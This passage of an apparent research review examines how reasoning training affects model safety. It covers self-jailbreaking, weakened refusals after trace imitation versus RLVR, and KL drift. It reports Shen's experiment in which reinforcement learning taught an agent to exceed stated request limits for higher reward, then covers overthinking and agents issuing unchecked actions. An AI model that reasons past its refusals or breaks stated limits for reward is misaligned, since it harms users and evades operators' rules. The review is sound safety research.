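Researchers disagree about whether this failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites an older skill. Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking is different, because the model retains the knowledge that it should refuse. Yan and colleagues classify reasoning-induced misalignment as a form of forgetting. The disagreement is partly about what counts as forgetting, since a model can keep its knowledge of harm and lose the tendency to act on it. The results rule out the simplest form of forgetting, in which the model can no longer recognise harm or refuse, because the probes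 still detect recognition and the R1 distillations refuse when they skip the thinking.

But s1.1-7B was already more compliant before it began to reason. This resembles the weakened refusals that Qi and colleagues saw in chat models after harmless fine-tuning. Those chat models may also have still recognised harmful requests. If so, recognising harm without refusing is not specific to reasoning training. Applying the same probes and classification questions to a chat model fine-tuned on everyday instructions would settle this.

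Self-jailbreaking also leaves a large share of failures unexplained. In Yong and Bach's tests, 40 to 80% of harmful answers followed reasoning with no sentence flagged as self-jailbreaking. Missed detections can't account for this, because GPT-5, which did the flagging, found 93% of the chains of thought that human annotators had marked. In some cases the reasoning may never have addressed harm. Yan and colleagues describe Qwen3 models that focused on producing a detailed tutorial and overlooked its purpose, and a third of the harmful thinking responses in Zhu and colleagues' study did not mention safety or ethics.

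## Imitation versus reinforcement learning as the cause

The largest of these losses against matched baselines so far, in s1-32B, OlympicCoder-32B and s1.1-32B, followed imitation of reasoning traces without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is still often blamed. The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, for example, lists unsafe behaviour among its unintended effects. To separate the effects of the two methods, researchers have to train the same starting model with each. Ideally, both versions also gain a similar amount of reasoning ability, because a model that barely changes can't lose much.

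### Harm rates before and after each route

Cho and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for harmful requests. They tested two imitation models, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, and six models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code, three of which they had trained themselves. They compared each model with the one it came from, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. The share of answers judged harmful was on average 24.75 percentage points higher after imitation (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 26.7) and 3.2 points lower after RLVR (2.3 to 4.1). They conclude that RLVR maintains safety.

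The RLVR average hides a split. Weighting the results for each model by the number of prompts reproduces both averages and shows where they come from:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful on BeaverTails (%) | Change over all five sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 → 38.0 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 → 52.6 | −8.8 |
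| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 → 28.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 → 14.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 → 17.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 → 15.7 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.9 → 27.5 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1-32B) | 9.9 → 50.3 | +34.3 |

Both falls come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without instruction tuning that gave harmful answers to most of the BeaverTails prompts before the training. The rate rose in the other four models, by an average of 2.4 points. The three runs that started from instruction-tuned models matter most here because those models already refused some harmful prompts, and all three got slightly worse. The 32-billion-parameter model's rise on BeaverTails, from 0.099 to 0.157, is about four standard errors if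 the two measurements are treated as independent. The study's significance test could not detect this rise because it pooled all six models and checked only whether the average had risen.

Even the reductions in harmful answers are hard to interpret. REINFORCE++ (a relative of GRPO) cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's harmful answers on BeaverTails by almost 25 points according to the study's first judge, but the score from the second judge, which rates harm from 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The first judge does not count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the model may have become less specific rather than more cautious.

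Imitation also improved reasoning far more than RLVR did. The 32-billion-parameter RLVR model went from 81.6% to 82.2% on MATH-500 and from four to five correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. OpenThinker-32B solved 18 of those problems and s1.1-32B solved 16. The study therefore compares a light RLVR intervention with two heavier imitation ones. A longer RLVR run might have weakened refusals further, but one can't tell from the data whether the effect would have approached that of imitation, which was roughly four times as large in one model and nine times as large in the other.

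### Reweighting the reasoning paths

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why RLVR should be safe. They imagine that for a given prompt the model first picks a reasoning path $r$ from a finite list and then writes it out. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(r)$ be the probability of the path before training, $g(r)$ the chance that it leads to a rewarded answer, and $s(r)$ the chance that the answer is safe. RLVR then looks for new path probabilities $q(r)$ that maximise

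$$F(q)=\sum_r q(r)\,g(r)-\beta\sum_r q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r)}$$

This is the RLVR objective for a single prompt, with a reward of 1 for success. The solution comes from defining a candidate

$$q^*(r)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_r p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $g(r)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\frac{q^*(r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r)}$. Putting this into $F$ cancels $p_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

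$$F(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $q=q^*$. At the optimum, training multiplies each path's old probability by $e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The effect on safety follows in one more step. Write $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$. The expected safety after training is the average of $s\,w$ over the old paths divided by the average of $w$. Subtracting the old expected safety gives

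$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

Safety therefore changes only if it covaries with the reward weight. If safe and unsafe paths earn the reward equally often, the safe share stays the same. Here is a case where they don't, with $\beta=0.1$:

| Path | Probability before | Success | Weight $e^{g/\beta}$ | Probability × weight | Probability after |
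|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 0.17 |
| Unsafe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 54.60 | 21.84 | 0.83 |

The unsafe path succeeds twice as often, but its weight is more than seven times as large, and the safe share falls from 0.6 to about 0.17.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the result far more sensitive to differences in success rate. The listed training settings use $\beta=0.0001$ for the 7-billion-parameter model and $\beta=0.001$ for the 32-billion-parameter one. With $\beta=0.001$, a path whose success rate is one percentage point higher gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight. If the safe path in the example succeeded 20% of the time and the unsafe one 21%, the safe share at the optimum would be below 0.0001. So with realistic settings, safety and reward must be almost perfectly unrelated for the guarantee to hold. Actual training stops long before this optimum, so the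 formula predicts real runs poorly.

Cho and colleagues prove that, when safety and reward are related, the change in safety cannot exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between the old and new path probabilities. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, this worst-case limit is 0.88. The safe share started at 0.6, so the limit does not rule out a fall to zero.

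The argument has a more basic problem because it treats each prompt separately. On mathematics prompts, practically every path is safe, so the covariance is zero and the theorem holds trivially. The objective does not include harmful prompts, so a model would get the same score whether it refused all of them or none.

Refusals can still change through the shared weights, perhaps through the overlapping neurons described by Yan and colleagues or the opposing directions described by Zhu and colleagues. The theorem does not account for this. Only the measurements support the claim that RLVR preserves refusals, and they show small increases in harmful answers from instruction-tuned models.

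### Why on-policy training forgets less

A better explanation for the difference between the routes is who writes the training text. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers (on-policy training), whereas trace imitation trains it on another model's text. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and plotted performance on the new task against average performance on six older benchmarks, including IFEval. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

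Scores on the older benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged as the new task improved with reinforcement learning, but fell with imitation, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Comparing the methods across a range of settings is fairer than comparing two finished models, because it compares versions that learned similar amounts. But the older benchmarks include no harmful requests, and a single average could hide a drop on IFEval.

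To find out what drives the forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task that they could train to completion. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit the network first gives the label 4 a probability of 0.3, the label 8 a probability of 0.1, and the odd labels 0.6 in total. It can become always correct by dropping the odd labels and keeping the proportions of the others, 0.75 to 0.25. The KL divergence from the old probabilities is then

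$$0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.3}+0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.1}=\log 2.5\approx 0.92$$

If the network instead imitates a teacher that always answers 8, it is just as accurate, but the divergence is $\log\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 2.30$. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of solution because it can only reward answers that the network already gives with some probability. Imitation trains the network towards the teacher's answers, however unlikely the network was to give them before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that imitation forces the model to spread its probability over everything in the target text, which can disrupt what it knew before.

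In the image task, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced it, compared with 71% for the language models. Two further tests support the idea that forgetting depends on this divergence rather than on the training algorithm. When the researchers trained the network on imitation labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Imitating the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

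GRPO also differs from imitation because it lowers the probability of wrong answers, which could have been the real reason it stayed close to the original model. The researchers therefore tried a version that learned on-policy from correct answers only, and it also stayed close. This result also counts against Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the key factor is whether a program can verify the reward.

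For instruction following at a larger scale, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base in three ways on the same mathematics questions. One version used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The other two imitated correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, written with its thinking mode on or off. The last column shows how far the model's hidden states moved on tasks that need little reasoning, after compressing them to their two main dimensions:

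| Version | Mathematics (average of four tests) | IFEval | Shift in hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7 | 69.2 | n/a |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 70.0 | 36.9 |
| Imitation, thinking on | 49.8 | 42.3 | 38.2 |
| Imitation, thinking off | 32.3 | 41.4 | 113.7 |

This comparison avoids the main weakness of Cho and colleagues' comparison, because the reinforcement-learning version gained at least as much in mathematics as the others. It also avoids a weakness of the MathIF comparison, where the starting models already broke most constraints and both training methods led to similar scores. Here the starting model scored 69.2 on IFEval, and its score fell by about 27 points after imitation, which is too large a drop to be due to chance on 541 prompts.

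The version trained on solutions alone, without the thinking, lost just as much, so long chains of thought are not necessary for the damage. Some of the loss may come from answers in the wrong format. The imitation versions scored 2.3% and 3.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented facts and normally calls for a yes or no. Guessing would score far higher, so most of their answers probably weren't in the expected form.

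Huan and colleagues also report a lower KL divergence after reinforcement learning than after imitation, which agrees with the small-scale results. The shifts in hidden states explain much less, since they were almost equally large on these tasks after reinforcement learning and after imitation with thinking, yet the IFEval scores differ by almost 28 points. Because the experiment started from a base model, it can't show how either method affects refusals learned in instruction tuning.

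### Three routes and six behaviours

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the view that reinforcement learning does little damage. The audit compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with instruction-tuned ones on harmful requests, toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy and recent news questions. It grouped the reasoning models by training route: "SFT" for the s1.1 models, "distillation" for the R1 distillations, and "GRPO" for models trained with reinforcement learning. SFT and distillation both train models to imitate reasoning traces, but they use different sets of traces.

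For toxicity, the models continued 1,200 offensive text openings, and an automatic scorer rated the result from 0 to 100. For stereotyping, they said whether they agreed with statements such as "Rich people are smelly", and a language model judged the responses. For moral judgement, they labelled everyday actions as "wrong" or "not wrong", so refusing to answer counts as over-refusal. These are averages for each group in per cent:

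| Measure | Instruction-tuned | s1.1 models | R1 distillations | "GRPO" models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral system prompt | 17.72 | 41.93 | 20.28 | 31.37 |
| Toxicity, system prompt forbids it | 13.46 | 40.89 | 13.77 | 20.89 |
| Stereotyping, neutral system prompt | 4.91 | 4.46 | 10.50 | 14.40 |
| Stereotyping, general jailbreak | 1.82 | 6.85 | 8.75 | 11.15 |
| Refusal of harmless moral questions | 0.52 | 82.73 | 32.00 | 15.77 |
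| Refusal of questions about events after training | 24.52 | 77.39 | 8.15 | 16.66 |

The s1.1 models look worst on toxicity and over-refusal, and the "GRPO" models on stereotyping. The two kinds of imitation, s1.1 and R1 distillation, also differ greatly. In the privacy test, where the prompt contained people's contact details and examples of refusing to reveal them, the s1.1 models leaked details 82.72% of the time, the R1 distillations 5.12% and the instruction-tuned models 22.36%. The choice of reasoning data therefore seems to matter a great deal, even among models trained by imitation.

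The test with harmful requests covered only the distilled models, whose safety score fell from 80% to about 20%. It therefore gives no evidence on whether reinforcement learning weakens refusals.

Some of the refusals in these results may also have been failures to give a verdict in the required form. The smallest s1.1 model refused 100% of the harmless moral questions when the prompt contained no examples, and 0% when it contained five worked examples. An overcautious model would be unlikely to stop refusing entirely after a few examples of the task.

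The averages are a poor basis for ranking the routes, because each group contains different models and the audit compares all of them with the same instruction-tuned average. When the detailed results are used to compare each model with the baseline the researchers assigned to it, toxicity under the neutral system prompt rises by 21.7 points for the "GRPO" models, 18.0 for the s1.1 models and 0.3 for the R1 distillations. This reverses the order of the first two and makes reinforcement learning look like the most harmful route.

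Some of the averages also depend mostly on one model. The three "GRPO" models had rates of 43.04%, 0.00% and 0.16% in the stereotyping test, and refusal rates of 46.40%, 0.20% and 0.70% in the moral test. Both high figures come from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, so its training history matters when interpreting the GRPO averages.

### What the "RL" models were trained from

According to the model card of Agentica's *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, its developers used reinforcement learning to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. That is one of the R1 distillations, which had already been through trace imitation. Kini and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so the difference they measured includes the imitation stage. Their own results contain the figures for the distilled parent, which makes a proper before-and-after comparison possible:

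| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Distilled parent | DeepScaleR, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral system prompt | 11.93 | 23.29 | 23.59 |
| Toxicity, system prompt forbids it | 10.49 | 17.95 | 18.52 |
| Stereotyping, neutral system prompt | 16.00 | 39.00 | 43.04 |
| Stereotyping, general jailbreak | 6.00 | 25.00 | 22.83 |
| Refusal of harmless moral questions | 0.00 | 49.80 | 46.40 |

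Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to DeepScaleR's toxicity and moved its other scores by at most about four points, some up and some down, so nearly all of the apparent damage was already present before this training. The middle column may not isolate the effect of imitation, because DeepSeek could have started from a different Qwen model. According to Jiang and colleagues, it did so for the 32-billion-parameter distillation.

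Kini and colleagues added a model trained on code, Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, to check whether the rise in toxicity was specific to mathematical training data. They found a similar rise and concluded that GRPO itself was responsible. But DeepCoder has the same distilled parent as DeepScaleR, and its toxicity of 23.85% was again close to the parent's 23.29%. Their shared parent better explains why the two models are similar.

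The other two "GRPO" models in the toxicity test are versions of Qwen3-4B, and they scored 26 to 27 points higher than Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. At least one of them, the original Qwen3-4B, can't have been trained from that baseline, because it came out before July 2025 (the "2507" in the baseline's name). It is unclear whether the other, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, started from the Instruct version or how much imitation its training included. The audit therefore contains no toxicity result that can be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

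NVIDIA's *Nemotron Research Reasoning Qwen 1.5B* also starts from the same R1 distillation, according to its model card. Comparing it with a chat model would again mix the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning. The same problem affects the high rate of harmful answers that Yong and Bach found in a Nemotron model. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning raised the distilled model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 44.05 to 66.02. This doesn't show that mathematics training alone would help, because the training data described in *Scaling up RL* included instruction-following tasks with verifiable rewards.

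The controlled evidence so far therefore points mainly to imitation of another model's text as the cause. RLVR on instruction-tuned models slightly increased harmful answers in the study by Cho and colleagues and left scores on general benchmarks nearly unchanged in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues. An important gap is that none of these studies trained an instruction-tuned model with RLVR alone until it reasoned as well as s1.1-32B and then measured its refusals.

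### KL drift as a diagnostic

If distance from the starting model predicts forgetting, developers could use it as a warning sign. Kini and colleagues estimated the KL divergence of three 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the prompts of their own tests:

| Prompts | s1.1-1.5B | R1 distillation | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news questions | 294.32 | 12.27 | 8.47 |
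| Moral questions, neutral | 409.57 | 26.59 | 19.28 |
| Toxicity, neutral system prompt | 474.24 | 357.40 | 345.65 |

The researchers observe that the models with the largest drift tend to have the worst results. This holds for over-refusal, where s1.1-1.5B has by far the most drift and the highest over-refusal rate. DeepScaleR is again close to its distilled parent, and slightly nearer than the parent to the instruction-tuned model. But three related models are too few to establish a correlation, and the researchers describe the analysis as diagnostic and not causal.

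Much of the drift could also come from length. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, so if two models differ by 0.1 per token, 200 tokens give a total of 20 and 4,000 tokens give 400. A reasoning model writes more, and its total can be large even if each token is only slightly unusual. For a chain of thought $z$ followed by an answer $y$, the total splits into two parts:

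$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y,z)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z)+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\mid z)\big]$$

The first part measures how unusual the reasoning is for the old model, and the second measures how unusual the answer is given that reasoning. Learning to write long reasoning raises the first part whether or not the model becomes less safe. The measure would be more useful if the divergence were reported per token, and separately for reasoning and answer.

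KL divergence also doesn't show the direction of a drift, so a model that starts refusing everything may score the same as one that stops refusing. In the stereotyping test with a neutral system prompt, s1.1-1.5B stayed at its baseline's level while DeepScaleR rose by 27 points, although DeepScaleR had drifted less on every set of prompts the researchers measured, which did not include the stereotyping prompts. Yan and colleagues likewise found only a weak average correlation between KL divergence and the change in harmful answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found a much better fit, but for general ability. A large drift is a good reason to run safety tests, but they are still needed when the drift is small.

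### Rewards that pay for breaking rules

Unsafe behaviour earns no reward in mathematics, which may be why RLVR on mathematics does little harm. In other tasks, breaking a rule can earn a higher reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) created such tasks and used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on them as an agent that uses software tools.

In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and may send requests to an external service, up to a limit that the instructions state but the software does not enforce. In every task, the agent can reach the basic goal within the rules, but some way of breaking them earns more reward than any permitted strategy. Reward and compliance therefore covary negatively, and these prompts are in the training set. The formula from Cho and colleagues predicts a loss in this situation.

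One version of the model received only the task reward $R$. The other received

$$R-\lambda I$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ was 1. The penalty changes which strategy is best as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds the extra reward from the violation. Suppose the best result within the limit is worth 0.7 and the best result beyond it is worth 1.0. The violation gains 0.3, so any penalty above 0.3 makes compliance the better choice. With $\lambda=1$, the violation is worth nothing.

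Shen tested each version in 48 attempts with a restricted limit. "Safe completion" means reaching the goal without ever breaking a rule:

| Measure | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done, restricted limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

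All three versions reached the basic goal in every attempt, so the fall from 72.9% to 25.0% comes entirely from broken rules. The fall is about five standard errors if the attempts are independent, though they are drawn from a smaller number of tasks. The model trained on the task reward alone also did more real work, including when the higher limit allowed it, so a developer who looked only at productivity would see an improvement.

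When the limit was higher, the model trained with the penalty used the additional requests in 93.8% of attempts and did more work than the starting model, so the penalty had not just made it more cautious overall. Under the restricted limit, it gave up most of the extra output, as obeying the limit requires. Starting the penalty after the model had learned to break the rules worked less well, and Shen describes the repair as partial.

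A model can learn to break rules even when only a minority of its training tasks reward violations. In a separate experiment, such tasks made up a quarter of the mixture, and the others could be solved in full without breaking a rule. At an early stage, the model committed rewarded violations in 18.8% of restricted attempts, compared with 81.3% after training only on tasks that reward violations. After 128 updates, the rate for the model trained on the mixture had reached 97.9%.

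Breaking the rule always earns more reward in these tasks, so the results can't show how common such incentives are in ordinary training data. Exceeding a request limit is also different from helping with a crime. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can quickly teach a small model to ignore a stated rule when doing so earns more reward, even though the training is on-policy. On-policy training tends to find solutions close to the starting model when several solutions earn equal reward, but here violations earned more.

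The effects of training also carried over to new tasks. Agents trained on two resource tasks were tested on 32 others, in which the rules for approving and publishing a document changed partway through. Both agents finished the work in every attempt, but the one trained on the task reward alone did so safely in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for the one trained with the penalty. A theorem that treats each prompt separately does not account for this transfer.

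## Overthinking

Reasoning models often write far more than a question needs. Researchers use "overthinking" for three problems: a model may spend extra tokens on an easy question without improving its answer, reason for so long that its answer gets worse, or plan instead of acting when it works as an agent. The first problem only wastes time and money, but the other two can lead to a wrong answer or an abandoned task.

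### Wasted tokens on easy problems

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of overthinking. When asked "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", reasoning models used on average about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary chat models (1,953% more) to reach the same answer. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview contained 13 solutions, some of them in binary and Roman numerals.

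On three sets of mathematics problems, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote two to four solutions per problem. Where a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. To measure the waste, Chen and colleagues calculated the efficiency of each response:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{tokens up to the first correct answer}}{\text{tokens in the whole response}}$$

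A response without a correct answer scores 0, and a model's score is its average over all problems. In the response with 13 solutions, the first correct answer came after 39 of 901 tokens, an efficiency of 4.3%.

On ASDiv, a set of elementary-school problems, QwQ-32B-Preview used 742 tokens per problem and scored 96.9%, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used 166 and scored 95.6%. On the harder MATH-500, QwQ used 2,408 tokens per problem and scored 93.0%, while Llama used 553 and scored 75.4%. The two models are unrelated, so thinking may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

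The efficiency measure is also strict, because it counts all checking after a correct answer as waste. Some checking is reasonable even if it usually finds no errors, because a model has no guarantee that its first solution is right.

Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, instead compared a model's usual length with the shortest correct answer that they had observed. For a set of questions $\mathcal D$, the mean excess is

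$$O_g=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal D}\Big(\mathrm{mean\ length}(q)-\mathrm{shortest\ correct\ length}(q)\Big)$$

Pu and colleagues report a model's mean excess, which is its mean answer length minus the length of the shortest correct answer from any model in the study. Suppose a model answers one question correctly three times, in 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens. Its mean is 600, so the mean excess is 400 tokens if no other model gave a shorter correct answer. If another model had solved the question in 50 tokens, the excess would be 550. Pu and colleagues also report the gap between the model's longest and shortest answers, which is 800 tokens here.

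On mathematics, science and logic problems, the mean excess over the shortest correct answer was below 500 tokens for seven of eight chat models and between 3,698 and 11,248 for five reasoning models. These figures depend partly on how many answers are sampled, since a larger sample may include a shorter correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, the shortest correct answer may also be a lucky guess.

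To test models on easier questions, Pu and colleagues wrote DUMB500, a set of 500 questions that people can answer effortlessly. Models that used more tokens were no more accurate on the mathematics questions, and they scored lower on the coding, conversation and everyday writing questions. Part of that drop comes from the grading, because the conversation and writing answers were also graded for conciseness.

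A third approach is to run the same model with thinking on and off. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3 models in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, and also tested the R1 distillations. They found that thinking models took 5 to 20 times longer on simple tasks, with little or no improvement. On simple reasoning, thinking mainly helped models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters.

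Their detailed results for the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, don't fit this threshold well:

| Test | Accuracy, thinking off (%) | Accuracy, thinking on (%) | Words, off | Words, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, grade 1 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 47 | 320 |
| ASDiv, grade 5 | 76.0 | 90.4 | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8 | 91.5 | 118 | 1,022 |
| Date arithmetic, easiest level | 95.9 | 99.4 | 71 | 261 |
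| Date arithmetic, hardest level | 8.7 | 45.4 | 324 | 3,336 |

A gain of almost 17 points on GSM8K is large for a primary-school test, but it may not have required long thinking. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 92.6% on GSM8K with about 220 tokens per problem. Perhaps the Qwen model without thinking wrote out too few steps, and a short worked solution would have been enough.

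Zhang and colleagues also divided the reasoning into smaller steps to see where the extra length came from. In one common pattern, the model found the right answer early and kept exploring alternatives. In another, it worked towards a single answer and reached it late. They propose that overthinking starts when the expected benefit of another step drops below a chosen threshold. This definition is better than one based on length alone, because a long chain of thought can be useful throughout.

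### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The survey by Hu and colleagues lists several studies in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. It also notes that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. That alone is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since a hard problem can cause both a long response and a mistake.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used reinforcement learning to train versions of three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying only how strongly the training penalised length. In many cases, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

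The peak did not appear for Qwen3-1.7B, where training without a penalty did as well as the best penalty or slightly better. When several versions are compared on a small test, the best score is also partly due to luck. Truncation could matter too, because training capped responses at 16,000 tokens, and an answer cut off before it finishes can't be correct.

To explain the decline, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem. They measured "mode accuracy", the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct, and "mode leakage", the average share of samples that give any other answer. Here is an invented case with ten samples for each of two problems:

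| | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 correct | 6 correct, 4 different wrong answers |
| Problem B | 2 correct, 8 with the same wrong answer | 5 correct, 5 different wrong answers |
| Accuracy of single samples | 60% | 55% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 10% | 45% |

With longer reasoning, the most common answer is right for both problems, but a single sample is less likely to be right. The real models showed this pattern at long lengths, where the accuracy of the most common answer kept rising while the accuracy of single samples levelled off or fell. A user who can take a majority vote over many samples might therefore prefer longer reasoning than a user who wants one answer.

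Other failures come from the content of the prompt. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which more thinking would make models worse. In the simplest, they told the model something like "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant probability statements or Python code, and asked for the number of fruits, which was always 2.

Two kinds of test varied the length of reasoning. The "controlled" tests prompted the model for a given amount of thinking, and the "natural" tests sampled five responses per question and sorted them by length. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both kinds of test. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural test.

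The Claude Opus 4 result is better evidence than the DeepSeek-R1 result that more thinking causes errors, because the researchers changed the amount of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 may have written more because it was already confused. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and with Python distractors its accuracy rose when the researchers asked for more thinking.

The reasoning traces show models returning to the irrelevant details after considering the simple answer. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models try to use everything in the prompt, which is often sensible but fails when some of the information is useless. When models predicted students' grades in another task, longer reasoning led some to rely on plausible but misleading features. Adding worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this.

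Accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning on four standard arithmetic test sets. The inverse-scaling tasks therefore show that additional thinking can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use. Questions that require recalling facts may be a more common case. Zhang and colleagues found negligible benefits from thinking on these questions, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more thinking can lower performance.

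### The Deterministic Horizon

Long reasoning can also fail because small errors accumulate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks where a model must keep track of an exact state, such as rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring items. The "depth" $d$ of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They assume that the error rate per step starts at $\epsilon_0$ and grows by a constant $c$ with each step, as attention spreads over more text. The chance of getting through $d$ steps without an error is then at most about

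$$P(d)=\exp\left(-\epsilon_0 d-\tfrac{1}{2}c\,d^2\right)$$

For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use $\epsilon_0=0.02$ and $c=0.001$. The formula then gives an accuracy of $e^{-0.25}\approx 78\%$ at depth 10 and $e^{-1.05}\approx 35\%$ at depth 30. The measured accuracies were 78% and 34%. This close match is expected, because they fitted the formula to these results. The deterministic horizon is the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%, which was between 19 and 31 swaps for the 12 models they tested.

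They contrast this with Wu and colleagues' explanation of the inverted U, in which errors also accumulate but the error rate depends on a step's difficulty rather than its position. In both explanations, a longer chain has more chances for error.

However, depth is a property of the puzzle, not a measure of how long the model reasons. A puzzle that needs 30 swaps takes more work than one that needs 10, so accuracy would fall with depth even if extra thinking did no harm. When Guo and colleagues asked the models to reason for longer on the same puzzles, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Their results explain why long exact calculations fail, but they are not evidence that thinking longer about a given problem makes the answer worse.

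They tried several remedies on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps:

- Telling the models the required depth added 3.6 to 6.9 points.
- Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length added 0.9 points.
- Giving the models a program that could solve the puzzles raised accuracy from between 17% and 42% to between 76% and 94%.

For this kind of task, passing the work to a program helps far more than adjusting the length of the reasoning.

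### Deliberating instead of acting

An agent can run a test or open a file instead of guessing what would happen. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, use "overthinking" for relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from its environment. They tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and identified three patterns:

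- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- **Rogue actions:** it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- **Premature disengagement:** it stops because it predicts success or failure without checking.

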